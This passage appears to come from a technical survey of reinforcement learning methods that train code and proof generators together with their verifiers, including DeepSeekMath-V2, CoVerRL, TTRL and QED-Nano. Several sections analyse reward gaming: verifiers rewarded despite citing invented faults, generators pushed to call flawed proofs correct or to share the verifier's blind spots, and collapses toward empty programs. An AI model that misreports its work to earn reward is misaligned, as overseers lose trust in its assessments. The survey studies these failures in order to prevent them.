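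For training, *V1* rescales each rating to a number $v$ between 0 and 1, and sets $y$ to 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier's reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \begin{cases} 1-|v_i-y_i| & \text{if } |v_i-y_i| \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the verifier scores a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, its reward is 0.9. If it scores the wrong one 0.6 instead, its reward falls to 0.45.

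The 0.2 threshold prevents the first of two collapses, in which the verifier gives every program a middling score. Suppose the verifier considers a program equally likely to be correct or incorrect. Without the threshold, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, while a guess of 0 or 1 earns the same on average but risks earning nothing. A verifier that was 70% sure would earn more on average by giving the likelier score, 0 or 1, but one that hasn't yet learned to tell programs apart gains nothing on average by guessing. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, and a guess still earns 0.5 on average.

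The second collapse is the loop described earlier, in which the generator submits empty programs that the verifier easily rejects. It can begin if *V1* trains the verifier on pairs of wrong programs. Unlike in the always-incorrect collapse in RL Tango, where the verifier also rejected correct solutions, every verdict here is right, so measuring the verifier's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

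The generator gets no reward for an empty program, so the pressure to write one presumably comes from training the verifier, which shares its weights. When every program for a problem fails, all of them get the same reward, so the generator's own training doesn't correct the drift toward empty programs. *V1* prevents this drift by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so the model has to keep solving problems to get any reward for judging them.

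The advantage of on-policy data in *V1* appeared on all three programming benchmarks. The comparison version trained its verifier on eight programs per problem that the base model had written beforehand. Both versions also trained the generator and chose their final answers by comparing candidates in pairs. As with RISE's offline version, a different share of correct answers in the older data may explain part of the advantage.

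Training on comparisons also improved the model's first attempt at a program. In *V1*, a model trained both to write programs and to compare them scored 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests, than a model trained only to write them. It wrote half as many programs per problem during training, because the other half of its attempts were comparisons.

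### When programs and tests share a mistake

In the CURE example, program C and the third test both ignore the word "distinct", so C passes that test. If most of the model's programs and tests contained the same mistake, choosing the program that passed the most tests would favour C over the correct programs. The tests' errors would no longer be independent, and adding more tests would only reinforce the wrong choice.

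*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes code and tests that share the same mistaken interpretation as a common-mode failure. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't adopt the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code often repeat its faults and catch significantly fewer of them than tests written independently.

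In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs and a second to write tests that those programs fail. They use two models because a single model that could see its own program might write easy tests for it. Letting the test writer see the program seems to help. Without that access, the smallest program-writing model's accuracy on HumanEval+, a standard programming benchmark, fell from 72.7% to 68.7%.

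The difference is probably that Code-A1 has a reference solution, which corrects the expected output of every test. If the test writer copies a misunderstanding from the program, the wrong expected output doesn't affect the program's reward. The test writer contributes mainly by finding inputs that expose mistakes.

Trusted tests can also be incomplete. One of Code-A1's problems is to find all the distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. One program passed every human-written test but listed the same set twice for inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0. The trained test writer learned to produce inputs like this. CURE would count that program as correct, so a test that exposed the bug could never earn a positive reward.

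Running a program therefore shows whether it passes a test, but not whether the test is right or whether the tests cover everything the task requires. Formal proof checkers have a similar limit, because they can't verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant.

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on execution alone. Its model writes both programs and tests. A fixed rule selects a group of programs that tend to pass the tests, and those programs earn a reward. A test earns a reward if a program from the group passes it, and more if copies of that program with small deliberate changes fail it. The extra reward discourages trivial tests.

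With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the average score on programming benchmarks from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the selection rule. Training with reference solutions and trusted tests reached 43.2%. Training only the program writer, using tests from a model that wasn't learning to test, lowered the score to 31.1% with a fixed set of tests and 32.9% with new tests at each step. This supports training both roles, although these two baselines also required a program to pass every test, even unreliable ones.

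The selection rules did not stay reliable as the model trained, and the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose. So Fan, Liu and colleagues adjusted the rule before each step using ten problems with trusted solutions and tests, and the final score rose to 42.2%. A few trusted examples may therefore help a lot, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The best fixed rule scored 39.8% without those ten problems and 37.1% when the model also trained on them, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

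## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof grader trained with its prover

Unlike a program, a proof written in ordinary prose can't be tested by running it. Formal proof checkers can help only if someone first writes the proof in a formal language. Answer keys are of limited use because many proof problems have no final answer. Models trained on final answers often approve proofs with obvious errors, so using their grades to choose among their own proofs gains little.

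*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek designed to create the missing generation–verification gap. Its verifier grades prose proofs without seeing a reference solution, and those grades are used to train a generator to write better proofs. By the end, models had fully replaced the mathematicians who supplied the verifier's first labels.

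### Expert scores and invented faults

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 training problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, giving priority to olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

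The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and ends with its own score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

or nothing if its response doesn't follow the required format. For a proof that an expert scored 0, the verifier earns 1 by giving it 0, 0.5 by giving it 0.5, and nothing by approving it.

The verifier can earn full reward under this scheme even when it invents a fault. For example, if a proof deserves 0 because it skips a case, the verifier is fully rewarded for scoring it 0 even if its analysis cites a division by zero that isn't there. A generator that used this analysis to revise its proof would try to fix the division instead of adding the missing case.

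To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added *meta-verification*, a check of whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify its score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. The verifier then trained again with the meta-verifier's rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ as an extra factor:

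$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

In the example, the verifier now gets no reward for inventing the division by zero. On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so ratings from experts would have been stronger evidence that its analyses had improved.

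Meta-verification can catch faults that the verifier invented, but not faults it missed. The instructions tell the meta-verifier to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This does little harm when an expert has scored the proof, because a verifier that approves a bad proof loses the score reward. Without an expert's score, the meta-check would not reveal the mistake.

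### What the generator earns

The verifier's score could serve as the generator's whole reward, but Shao and colleagues also wanted the generator to recognise its own errors. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The generator's instructions include the grading rules, and it ends each response with an analysis and a score in the same format as the verifier's. Its reward is

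$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

provided the format is right. Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the generator's analysis.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, naming real faults | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0, naming only invented faults | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, naming real faults | 0.62 |
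| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A generator that finds a fatal error in its draft gets a higher reward for reporting the error than for hiding it, but that reward is only 0.24, compared with 1 for repairing the error. This encourages the generator to check and revise its draft before it answers.

Admitting a flaw increases the generator's expected reward only if it can also identify the flaw. Suppose the verifier will give a proof either 0 or 1, with a 40% chance of a 1. Claiming that the proof is correct adds 0.24 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10 to the reward on average. Scoring it 0 adds 0.24 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14 if the generator can identify the flaw. If it has only a 50% chance of identifying a real flaw, the average gain falls to 0.07, and claiming correctness gives the higher expected reward.

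The reward also measures agreement with the verifier, which is not quite honesty. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that reports the error receives a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is correct receives 1. Training therefore pushes the generator to overlook the same errors as the verifier.

### Passing weights between the roles

Training proceeds in rounds, using GRPO for both the verifier and the generator. Each round trains the verifier first, then trains the generator from a copy of it, so the generator starts with what the verifier has learned about faults in proofs. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both grade and write proofs. Shao and colleagues produced this model by *rejection fine-tuning*, which means sampling many responses, keeping the good ones and training a model to imitate them.

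This arrangement is between sharing one network and training two separate ones. The generator and grader inherit each other's weights between rounds, so training in one role can improve the other. But while the generator trains, a separate copy does the grading, so an update to the generator can't make the grader more lenient. The final generator performs both roles in the contest results below.

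### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs labels for the new proofs. At first, experts supplied them with the help of several verifier analyses per proof, which pointed out possible faults. Shao and colleagues noticed that the experts were then mostly doing meta-verification, and that models learn this more easily than finding faults from scratch. They automated the process as follows:

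1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. Each analysis that reports faults gets $m$ meta-checks, and it counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the training data.

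Shao and colleagues don't give their values for $n$, $m$ and $k$, so this example uses made-up ones, with $n$ = 8 analyses, $m$ = 5 meta-checks for each critical analysis, and $k$ = 2. Five analyses approve the proof, one gives it 0.5, and two give it 0 because of the same gap. If most of the meta-checks on each of these two analyses confirm the gap, the label is 0. A majority vote among the eight analyses would have labelled the proof correct. The rule lets a minority's confirmed objection decide the label, which suits proofs because a single error can invalidate the whole argument.

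Analyzing a proof repeatedly makes subtle errors easier to catch. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one finds it is 81% with 16 analyses and 99.9% with 64. Training on these labels then teaches the verifier to find in one attempt errors that it used to find only occasionally, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search.

However, AlphaZero also learns from the result of each game, and this procedure has no equivalent signal. If the verifier never notices a proof's errors, the proof gets the label 1, however many analyses the verifier writes, and separate analyses by one model tend to miss the same errors. The next verifier then learns to accept such proofs, and the next generator earns full reward for writing them, so the two could drift together.

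In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure. The expert labels from earlier rounds probably limit how far the system can drift, since the verifier learned from them to recognize faults. But they don't cover kinds of error that appear only in the later generators' proofs.

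### The contest results, and who scored them

For the hardest problems, the final model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. In each round, it takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that list faults, and writes a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. It stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

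Experts scored the proofs from this search. The system's own verifier scored the results in the last two rows.

| Test | Result | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another, 73.8% of points | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
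| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | 99.0% | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | 61.9% | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Own verifier |
| 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024 | Scores rise as the model revises its proofs up to seven times | Own verifier |

The first two results reach gold-medal level. The best human score on the same Putnam contest was 90. The IMO-ProofBench percentages come from a chart in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced half, slightly higher than DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek's experts graded only their own model and took the other scores from the benchmark's authors.

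The contests also provide the best evidence that the verifier works. The proofs that experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model typically found real faults in its own best attempt. The evidence covers only 24 problems, but the proofs were new and difficult, and people judged them.

The results scored by the verifier are much weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator was trained to write proofs that successive versions of this verifier score highly, and GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so the comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2. On the problems proposed for IMO 2024, the model wrote 32 proofs per problem, and the proofs it rated highest also scored above average with the verifier. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator can accurately assess its own work. But the generator was trained to predict the verifier's scores, so some of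 the agreement would appear even if both were wrong.

Shao and colleagues say they scaled up verification to maintain the generation–verification gap as the generator improved. They don't report the gap or the verifier's accuracy after each round. The final scores show that the whole procedure produced a strong model, but not whether the verifier kept its advantage or how much the automatically labelled rounds contributed.

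### A fixed grader with a marking scheme

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, retested DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. The model scored 57.9%, compared with an average of about 80% across the benchmark's two halves in DeepSeek's own test. Most of the difference probably comes from the search DeepSeek used, since Qu and colleagues list none for DeepSeekMath-V2, but the change of grader may also matter.

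Their own prover was much smaller, with 4 billion parameters compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. It first learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs and then trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed grader, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The grader followed a separate marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 3 Pro. Each scheme has a maximum of seven points and lists the steps that earn points, the mistakes that earn none and the reasons for deductions.

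GRPO compares each proof's score with the average for the same problem, so a grader that adds the same number of points to every proof does no harm. Qu and colleagues chose their grader by a measure that ignores such shifts. If a person gives three proofs 1, 3 and 5 points and the grader gives them 3, 5 and 7, the differences from the average are −2, 0 and 2 in both cases, and the grader's error is zero. On 438 proofs that people had graded, a prompt that required strict use of the marking scheme reduced the average error from 1.43 to 1.21 points. On proofs more like those in training, with reference scores from Gemini 3 Pro instead of people, a model six times larger was barely better, with an error of 1.16 instead of 1.19.

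| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| QED-Nano, after reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| QED-Nano with a large search | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 |

The fixed grader raised QED-Nano's score on ProofBench, another set of proof problems, by more than 11 points, but made almost no difference on IMO-ProofBench. This fits the earlier evidence that a frozen verifier can help for a while. But much of QED-Nano's ability came from imitating a model that had trained with its verifier, so the result isn't a clean comparison with co-training.

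DeepSeek's search procedure, in which a model repeatedly checks and revises its own proofs, also raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54%, using 17 times as much text. The checks sometimes failed badly. In one proof, QED-Nano needed a function to be convex, which depends on its second derivative, but it computed the first derivative and called it the second. The function was not convex where the proof needed it to be, and the self-checks apparently missed this. This proof earned no points, while a simpler attempt without the search had earned six of seven from a human evaluator.

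The same evaluator looked for signs that QED-Nano had learned to exploit automatic graders and found no clear evidence. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most of the proofs, though Gemini occasionally gave slightly higher scores. They disagreed much more on a long, calculation-heavy proof for a geometry problem from IMO 2025, which Gemini gave 7 points and the evaluator gave 0. In that proof, QED-Nano defined $D$ as a certain sum of squares and later used $D^2$ for the same quantity. Qu and colleagues don't think the model was deliberately exploiting the grader, since other models often tried similar calculations on this problem.

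### Labels from several models, audited by people

DeepSeek's automatic labels came from its own verifier and meta-verifier. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used models from three companies to label their data. They trained only a grader, on 20,904 examples. Some were official solutions, student work or deliberately empty answers, but most were proofs that models had written, rewritten or completed after the researchers removed key steps.

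Each of these model-produced proofs got five verdicts, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if all five agreed. They grouped the proofs by problem source, writing method and model, and people checked a sample from each group. They discarded any group whose labels agreed with human judgment too rarely. In the 18 of 30 groups they kept, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average. This took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

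Because of the audit, these labels have a measured error rate, unlike DeepSeek's. But requiring five identical verdicts also removes many of the difficult proofs, which are the most useful for training a grader.

The verifier was rewarded only for a correct verdict, so a bad analysis that happened to reach one counted as much as a good analysis. Yang and colleagues saw the verifier begin to repeat itself, interrupt itself or jump to a verdict with little justification. Some of these responses still earned rewards, because even a random verdict is right about half the time. Once this behaviour became visible, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 updates. The team added a "fluency judge", another language model that checks for these symptoms and cancels the reward when it finds them. It flagged only 0.6–2.0% of responses in the period they examined.

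Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the fluency judge doesn't check the mathematics, so a well-written analysis with an invented fault still earns full reward if its verdict is right.

Response length caused another problem. Early in training, the verifier usually approved proofs in a few words and used many more to explain a rejection. GRPO gives each response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts more, which reinforced quick approvals. Giving every word equal weight led instead to long, repetitive analyses. A mixture of 60% per-response weighting and 40% per-word weighting kept training stable for more than 300 updates.

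The largest verifier, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of 238 human-labelled proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. Accuracy alone hides how often the verifiers approved flawed proofs, which is clearer in the results for the 8-billion-parameter version. Its accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, and a breakdown by type of error implies that the share of flawed proofs it rejected rose from about 44% to 57%. It accepted about 90% of valid proofs both before and after training. Training therefore helped most where the smaller verifier was weakest, but it still approved more than four in ten flawed proofs.

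### Comparing a verifier's reasons with an expert's

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, found the same weakness in much stronger models. They collected 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts marked the first fatal error in each proof and any smaller errors before it. One proof was supposed to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. It correctly shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists.

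Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the flawed ones. The models often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection only if its reasons also matched the expert's closely enough, the average rejection rate across 11 models fell by 12.3 points.

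They then trained a verifier with 35 billion parameters on about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs. Their meta-verifier compares each analysis with the expert's notes, so it can penalise missed faults as well as invented ones:

- 1 for a correct approval, or for a rejection that finds all the relevant errors
- 0.75 for a rejection that finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds minor false ones
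- 0.5 for a rejection with largely wrong reasons
- 0 for the wrong verdict

This is an easier task than DeepSeek's meta-verification, because the meta-verifier here is given the expert's answer. Its ratings agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time, but it works only on proofs that an expert has already analysed.

Kong and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs held out from training. The figures are percentages.

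| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| With about 1,200 repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Accepting only if all eight checks agree | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Rewarding the reasons improved the rejection of flawed proofs by 4.8 points, but the test was so small that this amounts to fewer than five proofs. Adding repaired proofs had a clearer effect. Most of the extra proofs that experts labelled were flawed, so the verifier learned to reject too many proofs, as in RL Tango. To restore the balance, models corrected flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and stronger models checked the corrected proofs.

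The final verifier did considerably better than GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of the flawed ones in the same test. But the verifier had an advantage because its training data included other proofs of the benchmark's problems. The result shows that it can judge new proofs of problems it has seen in training, but is weaker evidence that it can judge proofs of new problems.

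The benchmark also bears on DeepSeek's decision to pass weights between the roles. Across the 11 models, better provers tended to be better at rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). The correlation with overall grading was only 0.21, partly because GPT-5.5 rejected many valid proofs over trivial omissions. Practice at proving may help a verifier find errors without teaching it which ones matter. This evidence is indirect because it compares different models.

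### When every check has to agree

When Kong and colleagues required all eight checks to approve a proof, their verifier caught 85.0% of flawed proofs and approved 79.4% of valid ones, close to the rates for a single check. If the checks were independent, they would catch nearly every flawed proof but approve only about 19% of valid ones ($0.814^8$). The checks must therefore agree with one another most of the time, including when they are wrong.

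Different verifiers can complement each other better than similar ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that uses several versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One version learned from another model's proofs, analyses and meta-checks. A second was trained by reinforcement learning with DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, except for the self-assessment part. Moshkov and colleagues didn't compare this with the full reward, so we can't tell whether that part would have helped.

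The two versions each checked a proof eight times, and the system accepted it only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to decide which were correct. The version trained by imitation accepted 4.5% of the incorrect proofs on its own, and adding the other version's checks reduced this to 1.1%. Requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 checks raised the share to 17.0%.

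The strict rule also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. This is tolerable in a search because a rejected proof can still be revised, whereas a false acceptance ends the search on a wrong proof. But when the verifier is used as a reward, rejecting a correct proof penalizes the generator, and no later revision corrects the error.

One of the accepted proofs was completely wrong. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. It passed all 16 checks and eight more by the original Nemotron model.

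The system then entered IMO 2026, where official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, and the jury of outside models also gave it about 32 when it graded the proofs afterwards. The difference came entirely from two problems, where both sets of models gave credit for proofs that earned only one point each from the human graders.

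## CoVerRL: training both roles without correct answers

DeepSeek's automatic labels came from a verifier that had first learned from experts. Other methods use no correct answers at any stage. The simplest rewards a model when its answers to the same question agree, and CoVerRL adds a verifier that learns from the same agreement.

### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a test's questions, without the answers, before measuring its score on that test. This method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), uses the majority answer as the pseudo-label, as in concurrent work by Shafayat and colleagues. TTRL takes the vote over 64 attempts per question, then trains the model on 32 of them with GRPO.

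The gains can be large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Weaker models gained much less on AIME, and Mistral-Nemo's score fell from 0.8% to zero. Zuo and colleagues also found that a trained model could score higher than a majority vote among the starting model's answers, so it had learned more than to give its old majority answer on the first attempt.

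### How a wrong vote can give mostly right rewards

Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 15 twice, 12 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote picks 15 as the label, so the two attempts that gave 15 are wrongly rewarded and the one that gave 12 gets nothing. The other seven attempts are also wrong and correctly get nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are correct even though the label is wrong.

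After more training, eight attempts might give 15, one might give 12 and one some other number. Only one reward in ten is correct. In general, if a share $m$ of the attempts give the wrong majority answer and a share $c$ give the right answer, the share of correct rewards is $1 - m - c$, which shrinks as the attempts converge.

This measure makes the early stage look better than it is. In the first case, GRPO gives each attempt that answered 15 an advantage of 2 and every other attempt −0.5, including the one that gave the correct answer, 12. The update therefore reinforces the wrong answer and discourages the correct one. The model can improve on that question only through what it learns from questions where the vote was right.

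Voting also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote reduces all the attempts to a single answer, so a split of 34 to 30 produces the same label as one of 60 to 4. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote from round to round, and uses an external tool to correct it.

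In *CoVerRL*, Teng Pan and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Baidu measured this decline in a TTRL run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%. A correct label makes every reward correct, so all the wrong rewards came from questions with wrong labels. On those questions, the share of wrong rewards must have risen from about 17% to 67%.

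### CoVerRL step by step

CoVerRL uses one set of weights for solving and checking. For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. As verifier, the model reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. Unless more than half of the checks approve, training discards the question.
3. If the question survives, the verifier earns a reward for approving the majority solutions and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer. It makes the same number of checks on each side.
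4. Whenever a check rejects a solution, the model writes six revised ones, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.
5. A GRPO update trains the model on its solutions, checks and revisions together.

The equal numbers in the third step guard against the verifier learning to reject everything. In a comparison run without them, this happened, and accuracy after correction fell from about 45% to almost zero. That run also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

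When the verifier trains on equal numbers of majority and rare solutions, GRPO also concentrates on whichever kind is harder for the verifier. Its average push on a set of verdicts is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of approvals. If the verifier approves 95% of majority solutions and 50% of rare ones, the square roots are 0.22 and 0.5, so training pushes more than twice as hard on rejecting the rare solutions as on approving the majority ones.

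### Labels and solving accuracy

With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CoVerRL's label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of its rewards were correct throughout. The label figure presumably covers only the questions that CoVerRL keeps, so part of the rise comes from discarding more of the questions with wrong labels. The filter removed about 22% of wrong samples early on and nearly 50% later, along with about 5% of correct ones. If the vote were right on 70% of questions throughout, this filtering would leave 74% of labels correct at first and 82% later. The actual rise was larger, which suggests that the votes improved too.

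The next table gives average accuracy in percent on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA. CoVerRL trained on the separate MATH training set, without its answers.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

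CoVerRL outperforms TTRL by 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts, and by 4.7 to 5.9 points when the models from both methods may correct their answers. TTRL's models gain nothing from correction, which they were not trained to do.

Several ablations with the smallest model show where CoVerRL's lead comes from. Freezing the verifier lowered the first-attempt average to 33.4%, almost the same as TTRL's. Removing the filter but still training the verifier gave 34.6%, so practice at checking seems to help a little by itself. A much simpler filter, which dropped questions where the top answer had less than 20% of the vote, raised TTRL's average to 35.2%. That gain is more than half the size of CoVerRL's, although the filter's benefit to label accuracy faded as the answers converged.

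CoVerRL's lead over TTRL also depends on its looser cap on how far one update may raise a word's probability. With TTRL's tighter cap, CoVerRL's lead shrank from 3.8 to 1.3 points on first attempts and from 5.7 to 1.7 points after correction. TTRL collapsed when Teng Pan and colleagues trained it with the looser cap, so being able to use that cap is itself an advantage of CoVerRL, but the verifier's direct contribution looks smaller than the full lead.

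### Verification accuracy by benchmark

Each cell below shows how accurately the model judged its own solutions before and after training, in percent. The figure in brackets is the accuracy of giving every solution the same verdict, calculated from the trained model's solving rate.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 55.8 → 81.2 (69.0) | 28.5 → 64.4 (64.0) | 11.7 → 48.9 (90.2) | 38.7 → 57.9 (67.1) |
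| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.0 → 77.2 (55.9) | 50.9 → 76.2 (71.7) | 55.8 → 75.6 (83.7) | 56.9 → 55.2 (67.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 → 86.5 (76.8) | 30.9 → 70.9 (52.4) | 12.9 → 58.8 (85.4) | 35.7 → 58.4 (63.8) |

On MATH-500 and AMC, all three models do better than always giving the same verdict would, though the smallest barely does on AMC. None of them does better on AIME or GPQA. The smallest model's score of 48.9% on AIME implies that it still approves between 46% and 57% of its wrong solutions. That is an improvement on the untrained Qwen models, which approved almost everything, but the verifier is still weakest on the hard questions, where the vote is also most often wrong.

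### When a verifier can correct the vote that trained it

The verifier reads one solution at a time and doesn't see how many attempts agreed with it, so it has to rely on features that tend to go with rare answers across many questions. Suppose a slip such as a lost minus sign appears in 100 of the solutions it trains on, 80 with the rarest answer and 20 with the majority answer. Rejecting these solutions earns a reward 80% of the time, so the verifier learns to reject the slip wherever it occurs, including the 20 cases in which the majority answer was wrong. If the numbers were reversed, it would learn to approve the slip. A verifier trained this way can therefore catch mistakes that the model makes only occasionally, even when one of them wins a vote, but it can't catch a misconception that the model applies nearly everywhere.

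CoVerRL never directly rewards the verifier for rejecting the majority answer. If most of the verifier's checks reject that answer, CoVerRL drops the question from training. If only three of eight reject it, those three count as mistakes, even when the majority answer is wrong.

Two results suggest that the verifier learns more than which answers look popular. Its score on a mathematics part of RewardBench, a test that uses solutions from other sources, rose by 10 to 11 points. When the model's extended reasoning was turned off, its checks shrank from more than 500 tokens to a bare verdict within 100 steps, and its verification became less accurate.

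One of the paper's examples shows the limit. The task is to find the angle between two lines, which is 90°. The solution drops a minus sign, calculates about 115°, and then gives 120° as the answer. The verifier works through the problem again, drops the same minus sign, and rejects the solution because 120° doesn't match the calculation. The verdict is right, but the verifier missed the original error and would have accepted an answer of 115°.

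A verifier is less likely to repeat the solver's mistakes if it checks the answer by a different method. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (June 2026), Jiahui Li and colleagues have the verifier substitute a proposed answer back into the problem and look for contradictions. This works for an equation, but many problems have no such test. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the lack of a formal account of when self-made labels are reliable makes these methods harder to design.

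### Another test of a frozen verifier

Li and colleagues vary the verifier's role according to how much the attempts agree. When at least 60% of them give the same answer, the verifier trains on that answer as its label. When less than 40% do, the verifier screens the leading candidates, and they skip the question if none passes. In between, they use the vote alone to choose the label, because they found that verification added almost nothing there. Verification helped most at low agreement, raising label accuracy by up to about five points.

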